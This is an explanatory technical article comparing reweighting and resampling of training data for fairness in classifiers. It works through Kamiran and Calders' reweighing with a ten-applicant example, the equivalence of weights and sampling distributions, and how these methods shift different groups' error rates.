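# Reweighting and resampling training data for fairness: when they are equivalent and when they differ

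## What do reweighting and resampling do to a training set?

Reweighting and resampling change a training set so that a model trained on it treats groups of people more equally. Reweighting keeps every example and multiplies its contribution to training by a weight. Resampling builds a new training set by drawing examples from the old one with unequal probabilities, so some appear several times and others not at all. Both methods change how much each kind of example counts without changing the recorded information, such as a person's age, degree or outcome. They are usually used on data about hiring, lending or medical care, where one group's records contain fewer good outcomes than another's.

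### Training as an average

The models at issue are classifiers. A classifier takes a description of a person, x, and returns a prediction of a label, y, which in this section is 1 for a good outcome such as getting a job and 0 otherwise. A loss function, ℓ, turns each prediction and its recorded label into a number that is larger the worse the prediction. Training is a search for the model f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

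average loss = (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Every example has the same weight in the sum, 1/n, so a kind of example that makes up 40% of the data also makes up 40% of the terms. The formula does not depend on whether the recorded labels were fair, or even correct.

This is why skewed records produce a skewed model. Suppose an employer hired 80% of the men who applied and 40% of the women, and the model's only input is the applicant's sex. A common loss for models that output probabilities is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the label that occurred. If a share p of a group has the label 1 and the model outputs q for everyone in it, the group's average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. The model with the lowest loss therefore outputs 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women. If the employer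 then accepts everyone with an output above 0.5, all the men and none of the women are accepted, which widens the gap from 40 percentage points in the records to 100 in the decisions.

Real models use more information than sex, and the effect is rarely so crude. But in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan expect a model to reflect the disparities in its data unless there is some specific intervention, because learning algorithms have no general way to separate useful patterns from stereotypes. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) cite cases including language models that favour stereotypically male names when they screen résumés, and mortgage algorithms that approve fewer minority applicants even when the system has no access to race.

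In the hiring example, sex is the sensitive attribute, the variable that marks membership of the groups being compared for fairness. Deleting it from the data is often a poor remedy because other variables carry much of the same information. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) lists occupation, income and working hours among the possible proxies for gender. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained a decision tree to predict high incomes from US census records. The gap between men and women in its predictions was 16.48 percentage points with the sex column and 16.65 without it. On Dutch census data, deleting the column roughly halved the gap, so deletion can help, but it is unreliable.

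How the skew got into the records affects what one may do about it. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau whose past placements favoured white men for senior posts, and a medical survey in which one region's interviewer diagnosed anxiety more readily than the others. The labels are unreliable in both cases. Their third case is a bank that uses ethnicity as a stand-in for something it cannot observe, such as whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage. The bank's labels may be accurate, but acting on the pattern is still illegal.

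### Which equality?

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Writing Ŷ for the prediction and A for the sensitive attribute, it says that for any two groups a and b

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, compares only people who have the same true label:

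P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

This equalizes the true positive rate (the share of deserving candidates the model accepts) when y = 1 and the false positive rate (the share of undeserving candidates it accepts) when y = 0.

A model that predicts every label correctly reproduces the employer's rates of 80% and 40%. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero for both sexes, so it satisfies equalized odds but misses demographic parity by 40 points. Hardt and colleagues see allowing perfect predictions as a merit of their definition, equalized odds. They also object that demographic parity would let an employer choose carefully among the men and carelessly among the women, as long as the acceptance rates matched. However, equalized odds assumes the recorded labels are correct. If a prejudiced manager produced them, matching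 them equally well in both groups does not correct the prejudice, as Barocas and colleagues concede. They also prove that, for a binary label, a model cannot satisfy both definitions if the groups differ in their share of positive labels and the predictions are correlated with the label.

The method described below is designed for demographic parity. Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the favoured group's rate of positive outcomes minus the other group's, which is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. The same weights may not correct differences in error rates between the groups.

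One can pursue either kind of equality by altering the data before training (pre-processing), altering the training procedure (in-processing), or adjusting the finished model's outputs (post-processing). *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications, of which 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one. Caton and Haas describe the main idea of pre-processing as training on a "repaired" data set. Its appeal is that any learning method can be used after the repair, though this needs some qualification when the repair consists of weights.

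### Reweighing

Among the repairs that Kamiran and Calders studied is one they call massaging, which changes labels: it relabels some rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted, and equally many accepted members of the favoured group as rejected. They found this rather intrusive. Reweighing, their alternative, leaves the labels as they are. (Reweighing, without the t, is the name of this particular scheme, and reweighting covers any use of weights.)

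The scheme begins by sorting the training examples into cells. A cell holds all the examples that share one group and one label, such as women who got the job. Two groups and two labels make four cells. Every example in the cell with group s and label c then receives the same weight:

W(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c)

The weight for the cell with group s and label c is P(s)P(c) / P(s, c), where P(s) is the share of all examples that belong to group s, P(c) is the share that have label c, and P(s, c) is the share that have both. The numerator is the share the cell would have if group and label were statistically independent, and the denominator is its actual share. As Ionescu and colleagues explain, the weight is above 1 for a cell that is smaller than it would be under independence, below 1 for a cell that is larger, and exactly 1 when the two shares are equal.

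That these weights remove the association between group and label takes one line to check. A cell with share P(s, c), all of whose members carry the weight W(s, c), has the weighted share

P(s, c) × W(s, c) = P(s) × P(c)

which is the definition of independence. Dividing by P(s) gives the weighted rate of label c within group s, and the answer is P(c), whichever group one picks. The products P(s) × P(c) are the target distribution here, meaning the shares that the cells should have in the corrected data.

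The weighted shares of a group's cells sum to P(s), and those of a label's cells sum to P(c). Reweighting therefore moves weight between cells without changing the groups' sizes or the overall rate of good outcomes, and the weights of all n examples still sum to n. Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep the overall rate unchanged because a bank or university often has a fixed number of loans or places to give out. The formula fails if a cell is empty, because the denominator is then zero and there is no example to weight.

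In training, the weights enter the average from the beginning of this section. Each loss term gets its own factor:

weighted average loss = (1/n) × [ w₁ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

An error on an example with weight 2 adds twice as much to the total loss as the same error on an example with weight 1. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes reweighting as changing how much each data point contributes to the loss without changing the data points themselves.

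### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders illustrate this with ten job applicants, five men and five women. Their table lists each applicant's sex, ethnicity, highest degree, job type, and outcome. Four of the men and two of the women got a job, so the hiring rates are 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 percentage points.

For the hired women the calculation runs as follows. Half of the applicants are women and six in ten applicants got a job, so under independence hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the data. They make up 0.2. The weight is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. The other cells go the same way:

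| Cell | Applicants | Actual share | Share under independence | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hired women | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 2 |

In the weighted data, the men's weights add up to 5, and the hired men account for 3 of that. The totals for women are the same. Both hiring rates are therefore 60%, which is also the rate among all ten applicants. The model that predicts from sex alone would now output 0.6 for everybody.

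The example has only one rejected man, a non-native university graduate who had applied for a job in healthcare, and his weight of 2 makes everything peculiar to him count double. Ten people are far too few for any real use, and Kamiran and Calders say that they assume plentiful data. The zero applies only to the training data. A model trained on that data may still give men and women different rates of positive predictions, because their other characteristics differ. Kamiran and Calders argue only that its predictions are likely to discriminate less, and their experiments show reductions of varying size.

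The formula also works when the groups differ in size. Saini and colleagues apply it to ten candidates in a fire department's promotion exam, seven white and three Hispanic. Five of the white candidates and one of the Hispanic candidates were promoted. The weights are 0.84 for each promoted white candidate, 1.4 for each white candidate who was not promoted, 1.8 for the promoted Hispanic candidate and 0.6 for each of the other two Hispanic candidates. The weighted promotion rate is then 60% in both groups, the same as the overall rate before weighting.

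### Drawing a new training set instead

Kamiran and Calders also give a procedure that produces no weights at all in the data handed to the learner. They call it Uniform Sampling. It starts from the same W(s, c), but multiplies it by the number of examples in the cell and treats the result as a number of draws. For the ten applicants these are the totals in the last column of the table: 3 draws from the hired men, 2 from the rejected men, 3 from the hired women and 2 from the rejected women. Within a cell every member has the same chance at each draw, and the draws are with replacement, so that an applicant who has already come up can come up again. (A variant, Preferential Sampling, picks borderline cases to repeat or drop.)

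The new training set again has ten rows, five for men and five for women, with three hired in each group. The procedure fixes the number of draws from each cell in advance, so the gap in hiring rates is zero whichever individuals it draws.

The individuals do change, though. The procedure requires two rejected men and there is only one, so he must appear twice. Repeating examples from a cell that is too small is called oversampling. The hired women are also oversampled, with three draws from two women, so at least one of them appears more than once. One time in four, all three draws pick the same woman and the other disappears from the data, even though her cell was supposed to grow. The hired men and the rejected women are undersampled, which means that examples are dropped from a cell that is too large. With three draws from four men and two draws from three women, at least one person in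 each cell is left out.

In the fire department example, the promoted white candidates have a total weight of 5 × 0.84 = 4.2, but resampling has to draw a whole number of people. After rounding, the promotion rates match only approximately. This hardly matters in a training set of many thousands.

Weighting does the same job as sampling without dropping anyone from the data, but Kamiran and Calders point out that "not all classifier learners can directly incorporate weights". They recommend using the weights directly for methods that count how often things occur, since these can add up weights in place of counts. Other learning programs have no input for weights. They can still train on a resampled data set, because it is an ordinary data set with some rows repeated and others missing.

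Most later work distinguishes the two methods in the same way. According to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), reweighing is enough on its own when the training algorithm uses weights, and otherwise one has to sample individuals according to those weights. Hort and colleagues classify reweighing as a form of sampling, with direct use of the weights as an option for models that can process them. The fairness toolkit AIF360 includes a reweighing step that assigns a weight to each combination of group and label before any classifier is trained.

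For the ten applicants, the total weights and the numbers of draws are the same four figures, 3, 2, 3 and 2. But the weighted training set contains all ten people, while a sample drawn by Uniform Sampling can contain at most eight of them. On this account, the choice between weights and a sample depends only on whether the program accepts weights. The difference in who is included leaves open whether these are two forms of one method or separate methods with the same target.

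## Why does a set of weights define a sampling distribution, and the reverse?

Reweighing and Uniform Sampling gave the four cells of the ten applicants the same totals, and this will happen with any data. Dividing non-negative weights by their sum turns them into drawing probabilities. Conversely, the average number of times a sampling scheme draws an example serves as that example's weight. This equivalence of losses holds for every model and every loss function, but the trained models are the same only under further conditions.

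### From weights to probabilities

Let w₁, …, wₙ be the weights of the n training examples, none of them negative and at least one positive. Define

pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

These numbers sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the training examples. Now fix a model f, draw one example from this distribution, and compute the model's loss on it. The expected value is

p₁ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + pₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) = [ w₁ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

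The right-hand side is a weighted average loss. Reweighing's weights sum to n, so this is exactly the loss that reweighing minimises. If the weights have a different sum, dividing by n instead of by their sum multiplies every model's loss by the same constant, so the same model still has the lowest loss.

For the ten applicants, the probability is 0.075 for each hired man, 0.2 for the rejected man, 0.15 for each hired woman and about 0.067 for each rejected woman. Suppose a model is wrong only about the rejected man and one of the hired women. Its weighted error is (2 + 1.5) / 10 = 0.35. The chance that a single draw picks one of those two people is 0.2 + 0.15, which is also 0.35.

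Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003) gave this result its general form in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*, and called it a "folk theorem". Their subject was unequal costs: missing a large fraud, for instance, costs a bank more than missing a small one. Let D be the distribution that produces examples, each with a description x, a label y and a cost c for getting it wrong. Define a new distribution in which expensive examples are more common in proportion to their cost:

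D̂(x, y, c) = D(x, y, c) × c / E[c]

Here E[c] is the average cost under D. For any classifier, the expected cost under D equals E[c] times the error rate under D̂. Since E[c] does not depend on the classifier, the classifier with the lowest error rate under D̂ also has the lowest expected cost under D. A learner designed only to minimise unweighted errors can therefore minimise expected cost, provided its training data come from D̂.

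Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) contains an earlier theorem of this kind for two labels. Suppose a classifier accepts everyone whose chance of a positive label is at least p₀, and the user wants the cut-off to be p* instead. The remedy is to multiply the number of negative examples by

p* / (1 − p*) × (1 − p₀) / p₀

To make a classifier with a 50% cut-off accept everyone with at least a 20% chance of being positive, one keeps a quarter of the negatives. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression as a weight on the negative examples in the loss, so one can instead keep all the negatives and give each a weight of 0.25. Elkan also argued that changing the balance of the examples has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision tree methods produce. The theorems are about the best possible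 classifier, which a particular program may not find.

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, apply the same algebra to training data that over-represent some kinds of people. They give each example the weight

w = (its probability in the population) / (its probability in the biased data)

and prove that the weighted error, averaged over all the training sets one might have collected, equals the error in the population. Reweighing's formula is a ratio of this type. The proof requires that every kind of example in the population has some chance of appearing in the data, and an empty cell violates this. There is a difference in what the target is, however. For Cortes and colleagues it is a real population, the one that supplies the test cases. Reweighing's target is a population in which sex and hiring are unrelated, and nobody may ever have observed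 one.

### From sampling to weights

Suppose someone draws m examples with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let Nᵢ be the number of times example i comes up. The expected value of Nᵢ is m × pᵢ. If m = n and the weights sum to n, this is exactly wᵢ. The average loss on the drawn sample is

(1/m) × [ N₁ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + Nₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

and putting in the expected counts gives back the weighted average loss. An example's implied weight, under any sampling scheme, is therefore the number of times one expects to draw it.

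Uniform Sampling makes three draws from the two hired women. Each woman has a 1/2 chance of being picked on each draw, so she is expected to appear 3 × 1/2, or 1.5, times in the sample. It makes two draws from the three rejected women, so each of them is expected to appear 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67, times. For all ten applicants, these expected counts equal the weights that reweighing assigns.

Different sampling schemes can have the same implied weights. Ten independent draws from the whole pool, with the probabilities given above, would give the same expected counts as Uniform Sampling, but the cell sizes would vary from sample to sample. The only rejected man, whom Uniform Sampling always includes twice, would be missing from about 11% of the samples (0.8¹⁰).

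After sampling, row i appears Nᵢ times, so training on the sampled rows means minimising a weighted loss with the whole numbers N₁, …, Nₙ as weights. The theory of the bootstrap, a statistical method that draws many new data sets from one original, usually uses this notation. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) defines the resampling weights as the number of times each row appears in a resample. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey of fairness and related problems, likewise writes a reweighted data set as one in which example i appears wᵢ times.

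So every resampled training set is a weighted one. The converse takes slightly more work, because three quarters of a person cannot appear in a data set. Cortes and colleagues note that one could turn a weighted sample into an equivalent unweighted one by letting the multiplicity of each point, the number of copies of it, reflect its weight. With reweighing's weights for the ten applicants, this works if one multiplies everything by 12: 9 copies of each hired man, 24 of the rejected man, 18 of each hired woman and 8 of each rejected woman. The result has 120 rows, and its average loss equals the weighted average loss exactly, for any model. (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023), in *FairWASP*, avoid the multiplication by choosing fairness weights that are whole numbers from the start.)

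Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, work this out for logistic regression. That model adds up a person's characteristics, each multiplied by a coefficient, adds a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability q(x). Training maximises the log-likelihood, which is the total log loss with its sign reversed. With N₁ positive and N₀ negative examples, they give the positives more weight when they are scarce:

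N₀ × (sum of log q(x) over the positives) + N₁ × (sum of log(1 − q(x)) over the negatives)

Multiplying a term by N₀ is the same as writing it N₀ times. The formula is therefore also the ordinary log-likelihood of a data set with N₀ copies of each positive example and N₁ copies of each negative one, and each label then has N₀ × N₁ rows. With six hired and four rejected applicants, that means four copies of everyone who got a job and six of everyone who did not, or 24 rows of each. (Unlike reweighing, this balances the labels and ignores sex.)

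For exact copies, the two log-likelihoods are identical. Guéneau and colleagues extend this claim to extra rows drawn at random, describing the fitted model first as "very similar" to the reweighted one and then as equivalent to it. "Very similar" is accurate, since random draws rarely produce equal numbers of copies.

They also show what the rebalancing does to the model. If the characteristics of both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, changing the shares of the labels alters only the intercept. Going from six in ten to an even split lowers it by log(1.5), about 0.41, which takes an applicant with a predicted chance of 0.6 down to 0.5. A formula in Autor and colleagues gives the same answer without assuming normal distributions. If q is the true chance of a positive label for people of a certain description, the best prediction under label weights w₁ and w₀ is

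w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

With q = 0.6 and weights of 4 and 6, the best prediction under reweighting is 2.4 / 4.8 = 0.5. Resampling such people in proportion to those weights also gives an expected share of positives of 0.5, so both methods have the same best possible prediction.

### Treating the two as one

Many researchers take the correspondence between weights and sampling distributions for granted. For example, *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, describes Kamiran and Calders' reweighing as using weights to resample the data with replacement, which is the sampling method they proposed as an alternative to reweighing.

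Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, found the same habit among people who train language models on many languages at once. Some implement loss weights by changing how often they sample each language, and others implement sampling probabilities by multiplying the losses. Li and colleagues thought that nobody had rigorously established the equivalence, and they prove it for a common scheme called temperature sampling. If language i has |Dᵢ| examples, the scheme samples it with probability proportional to |Dᵢ| raised to the power 1/τ. The temperature τ is a number the user picks: at τ = 1 each language gets its natural share, and higher values move the shares towards equality. The matching loss weight is

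wᵢ = (share of language i at temperature τ) / (share of language i at temperature 1)

In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the model learned to translate English into French from 40 million sentence pairs and into Romanian from 600,000. At τ = 5 the formula raises Romanian's share from 1.5% to about 30%. Dividing each language's new share by its natural share gives the equivalent weights, roughly 20 for each Romanian example and 0.7 for each French one. The proof of equivalence consists of multiplying this ratio by the natural share, which cancels. The identity adds little to the folk theorem of 2003, but it is useful because Li and colleagues explicitly restrict it to training that uses the whole data set at every step.

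Autor and colleagues identify one case in which a single weight per example cannot replace resampling. When there are three or more labels and each kind of mistake has its own cost, an earlier method includes the same example several times, in proportion to its various costs. Weighting can express this if the rows are duplicated first and each copy gets its own weight.

### Preferential Sampling as a set of weights

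The cell totals don't determine which people to remove or duplicate. Preferential Sampling, the other procedure in Kamiran and Calders, chooses people near the border between hired and rejected, because Kamiran and Calders believe that past discrimination is most likely to have decided those cases. It finds them by giving each person a score. For the ten applicants, the score is the chance of being hired according to a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats a person's characteristics as independent of one another once the label is known. The procedure shrinks a cell by removing the member closest to the border and enlarges a cell by duplicating the closest member.

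The hired men have to go from four to three. The lowest score among them is 69%, so that man is dropped. The rejected women have to go from three to two, and the one with the highest score, 40%, goes. The hired women need a third member, so the one with the lower score, 76%, appears twice. The only rejected man also appears twice. Writing these decisions as weights gives the last column:

| Applicant | Outcome | Score | Reweighing | Preferential Sampling |
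|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native man, high school, board | Hired | 98% | 0.75 | 1 |
| Native man, university, board | Hired | 89% | 0.75 | 1 |
| Native man, high school, board | Hired | 98% | 0.75 | 1 |
| Non-native man, high school, healthcare | Hired | 69% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Non-native man, university, healthcare | Rejected | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| Non-native woman, university, education | Rejected | 2% | 0.67 | 1 |
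| Native woman, high school, education | Rejected | 40% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Native woman, no degree, healthcare | Hired | 76% | 1.5 | 2 |
| Non-native woman, university, education | Rejected | 2% | 0.67 | 1 |
| Native woman, high school, board | Hired | 93% | 1.5 | 1 |

The two columns have the same cell totals, and therefore the same hiring rates, but their values differ for nine of the ten people.

Both methods strengthen the link between ethnicity and hiring in this data. In the original records, five of the six native applicants got a job and one of the four non-native applicants did, a gap of 58 percentage points. Reweighing widens the gap to 70 points, mainly because the rejected man with the weight of 2 is non-native. Preferential Sampling removes the only non-native applicant who was hired and the only native applicant who was rejected. In its training set every native applicant is hired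 and every non-native applicant is rejected, so a model could reach zero error using ethnicity alone. Ten records can't show how often this happens in real data, but removing borderline cases generally makes whatever separates the hired from the rejected look sharper than it was.

A learner that accepts weights could use the last column directly, without resampling. Preferential Sampling would then be a reweighting method with the same cell shares as reweighing but a different effect. Kamiran and Calders single out Preferential Sampling and massaging as especially effective at reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy. If cell shares alone determined the effect, Preferential Sampling could not have differed from reweighing.

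Some derivations of the equivalence make this easy to miss. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, consider two groups that make up shares a₁ and a₂ of the population, and find that reweighting and resampling both lead to the loss

a₁V₁ + a₂V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the losses of the two groups. To keep things simple they assume that every member of a group has the same loss, though they note that one could relax this. Under that assumption it cannot matter which members the sample contains. With real people it does matter, unless the sampling inside each cell is blind to everything about them.

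Within a cell, Uniform Sampling chooses people without regard to their characteristics, which is why it comes close to reweighing when the data are plentiful. *Random Jump Forests* (2026) studies random forests, in which each decision tree learns from its own resample, and proves that averages over a resample approach the true average as the data grow. The proof assumes that the resampling weights are exchangeable (no example has a special position in advance) and independent of the values being averaged. Uniform Sampling meets both conditions within a cell. Preferential Sampling chooses people by a score that depends on their characteristics, so more data will not bring it closer to reweighing.

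### When are the trained models identical?

Any given model has the same average loss on the ten applicants with reweighing's weights as on the 120-row data set of copies. But training on each is guaranteed to produce the same model only if several conditions hold.

The equivalence requires a learner that uses the data only through a sum of losses, with one term per example, as logistic regression does. A decision tree program that can't split off fewer than five rows doesn't meet this requirement, because five copies of a row satisfy the five-row minimum but a single row with a weight of 5 may not.

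The optimiser, the procedure that searches for the best model, also has to reach the minimum, and there should be only one. If several models share the lowest loss, the loss does not determine which one the optimiser finds. Gradient descent, which improves the model in small steps, is a partial exception. If it computes every step from all the data, weighting and sampling take the same steps from the same starting point, and their models agree even if both stop early. The theorem in Li and colleagues covers this case, and An and colleagues also expect deterministic gradient descent to arrive at similar solutions. With small random batches, the steps agree only on average. Li and colleagues used such batches in their translation experiments, where sampling always converged faster than weighting, although both eventually reached the same validation loss (the loss on examples held out from training).

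Regularisation is easy to get wrong. It is a penalty that keeps a model simple, and Cortes and colleagues write the full objective as

weighted loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. Many programs add up the losses instead of averaging them, and the sum over 120 rows is 12 times the weighted sum over ten. The same λ then has a twelfth of its former influence. As an example, take a model that outputs one number θ for everybody, with squared error as the loss and λθ² as the penalty. The best θ is the total weight of the hired applicants divided by the total weight of all applicants plus λ. With λ = 10 the weighted data give 6 / (10 + 10) = 0.30 and the copies give 72 / (120 + 10) = 0.55. Raising λ to 120 for the copies brings the answer back to 0.30.

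Finally, the sample has to match the weights exactly, as the 120 rows do and a random draw generally does not. How much a mismatch matters depends on the learner. Cortes and colleagues call a learner distributionally stable if a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the loss at any point. They prove this for a family of regularised methods that includes kernel ridge regression and support vector regression. For these, if two weight vectors, each scaled to sum to 1, differ by a total of d across all the examples, the loss at any point differs by at most

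σ²κ²d / (2λ)

Here σ bounds how fast the loss can change with the prediction, and κ bounds the kernel, the function these methods use to measure how similar two examples are. Deleting one of ten equally weighted applicants gives d = 0.2. Switching from reweighing to Preferential Sampling gives d = 0.38, so by this measure the change is nearly twice as large. The bound gets weaker as λ shrinks, and without regularisation it provides no guarantee.

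### Equal expected losses, unequal average models

The mismatch does not, in general, average out: the average of the models trained on many resampled data sets can differ from the model trained with weights. The expected loss on a resampled data set equals the weighted loss for any model fixed before the draw, but the learner fits its model to the sample after the draw.

Suppose hired applicants carry 60% of the weight in a pool, and a learner can only accept everybody or reject everybody. Trained on the weighted pool, the learner accepts everybody, because that rule has an error of 40% and rejecting everybody has an error of 60%. If the learner instead trains on five people drawn independently from the pool, with probability proportional to weight, each rule's expected error is the same. But rejected applicants are the majority in 32% of such samples, and the learner then rejects everybody.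 Averaged over many samples, the trained models accept 68% of people, while the model trained with weights accepts all of them. The average training error also falls, from 40% to about 30%, because each model is fitted to its own sample.

Finding a minimum is not a linear operation, so minimizing an average loss usually gives a different result from minimizing each loss separately and averaging the results. The two coincide in special cases, such as when the model is a single mean and the number of draws is fixed. The mean of the resampled means is then the weighted mean. Most classifiers have no such rule.

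Bagging averages many models trained on resamples, and the literature on it treats that average as an estimator in its own right. *Ensemble linear interpolators* (2023) defines it by fitting a model to each resample separately and averaging the fits. *Asymptotics of resampling without replacement in robust and logistic regression* (2024) shows that its performance depends on the size of the subsamples. At any given size, every example is equally likely to enter the subsample, so the implied weights, once scaled to sum to 1, are the same for all sizes. The average model must therefore depend on more than the implied weights.

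Averaging reduces the scatter. *On the asymptotic properties of a bagging estimator with a massive dataset* (2023) reports simulations with 200,000 observations and subsamples of 2,000, in which the mean squared error fell steadily as the number of subsamples grew from 50 to 2,000. However, averaging does not reduce bias, the systematic error that all the fits share. Ordinary least squares regression has no such bias when the linear model is correct, but logistic regression usually has some in small samples. Someone who resamples for fairness normally draws one training set and keeps the resulting model, so they don't benefit from averaging.

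## Which effects on groups do both methods share?

Reweighting and resampling can aim at the same target distribution, and that target determines which groups gain and which lose. If a target lowers one group's predicted chances, it does so whether the learner receives weights or a resampled data set. Switching from reweighing to sampling with the same cell shares therefore won't remove an unwanted effect. Most experiments on particular targets used weights, but much of what they found follows from algebra that applies to both methods.

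### Missed cases under reweighing

Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighing on simulated people so that they knew everyone's true label. An event such as a disease depended on three random characteristics and on whether a person belonged to group A or group B. The prevalence, or share of members with the event, was always 10% in group B and was 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A, which made up either 20% or 50% of the people. The researchers repeated each of these six conditions 3,000 times, with 7,000 people for training and 3,000 for testing. Each time, they trained six classifiers with and without the weights: two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting (a sequence of trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones) and a small neural network. The cut-off for a positive prediction was a probability of 0.5.

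With logistic regression, reweighing roughly halved the gap in positive predictions between groups wherever their prevalences differed. It also narrowed the gap in the false negative rate (the share of true cases that a model misses), and a hospital might well adopt it for that reason.

How reweighing narrowed the gap in false negative rates depended on which group was the minority. In the case people usually have in mind, where the minority had the lower prevalence, reweighing cut the minority's false negative rate by 11.2 percentage points and raised the majority's by 2.0. When the minority had the higher prevalence, its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, while the majority's fell only from about 41% to 39%. The gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of that improvement came from missing more cases in the minority, about 82 more per 10,000 members of that group.

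Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every condition and with every classifier, partly because of the group sizes. Among 10,000 people, the minority has 2,000 members and about 270 cases, so a 6.1-point rise in its miss rate means about 16 more missed cases. The majority has 800 cases, and the smaller improvement in its miss rate means about 17 fewer, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the total.

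All six classifiers missed more cases in a minority with the higher prevalence, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The decision tree started with almost no gap between the groups, but reweighing created one of 4.3 points, to the minority's disadvantage.

These results assume that the labels are correct. Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show that reweighing can help or harm the same group, depending on how its cases were recorded. If a minority really has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighing lowers its predicted risk, and more of its members go without care. But doctors are less likely to screen or treat mothers from racial and ethnic minorities. If many of their cases are never recorded, the group's prevalence appears lower than it is. Reweighing then raises its predicted risk, which may partly correct the error.

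### The shift in log-odds

One can derive the size of the effect from the weights. Within group g, reweighing gives each positive example the weight P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 1 | g) and each negative example the weight P(Y = 0) / P(Y = 0 | g). Consider the members of g who share a description, and let q be their true chance of a positive label. Their odds are q / (1 − q), and weighting multiplies these by the ratio of the two weights. Write logit p for the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and q′ for the chance in the weighted data. Then

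logit q′ = logit q + [ logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | g) ]

The term in brackets is the shift that Ionescu and colleagues give. It is the same for every group member, whatever their other characteristics.

For a minority that makes up 20% of the population and has a prevalence of 13.5%, with 10% in the majority, the overall prevalence is 0.2 × 0.135 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.107. The minority's shift is

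logit 0.107 − logit 0.135 = −2.12 + 1.86 = −0.26

and the majority's is −2.12 + 2.20 = +0.08. The overall prevalence lies close to the majority's because the majority supplies most of the people, so the minority has further to move. A minority patient with a true risk of 55% gets a prediction of 48%, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the model misses her if she is ill.

The formula holds in large samples for a logistic regression that describes the data correctly, includes the group as an input and has no regularisation. In the simulations, the predictions of tree-based models shifted less. The simulated patients' other characteristics were also independent of their group, which is rarely true of real patients. Hospitals often leave race out of their models, so only proxies for it remain, and the shift may then differ between people in the same group.

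Ionescu and colleagues tested only weights, but for large data sets we can infer fairly safely that resampling would also raise the minority's false negative rate. The expected number of copies of each example under Uniform Sampling equals its weight under reweighing, so the shift should be the same.

### Group-specific cut-offs

A theorem about both methods supports this inference. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, look for the most accurate classifier whose disparity between two groups stays within a chosen limit. Without a limit, the most accurate classifier accepts everyone whose chance of a positive label is above one half. With a limit on the gap in positive predictions, it still compares each person's chance with a cut-off, but each group has its own. If group 1 has the higher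 rate of positive predictions, and p₁ and p₀ are the two groups' shares of the population, the cut-offs are

1/2 + t / (2p₁) for group 1 and 1/2 − t / (2p₀) for group 0

where t is the smallest number that brings the gap within the limit. The divisions by p₁ and p₀ mean that the smaller group's cut-off moves further. If group 1 is a 20% minority and t is 0.02, its cut-off rises to 0.55 and the majority's falls only to about 0.49.

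Under Elkan's 2001 rule, multiplying a group's positive examples by 1 − H and its negative examples by H makes a learner that assumes a cut-off of one half use the cut-off H for that group. Zeng and colleagues prove, separately for sampling and weighting, that doing this in each group gives the most accurate classifier within the fairness limit. In their Fair Up- and Down-Sampling, 1 − H and H multiply the shares of the group's positive and negative examples in a new data set, up to a constant for each group. In Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification, they weight the two kinds of error in the loss.

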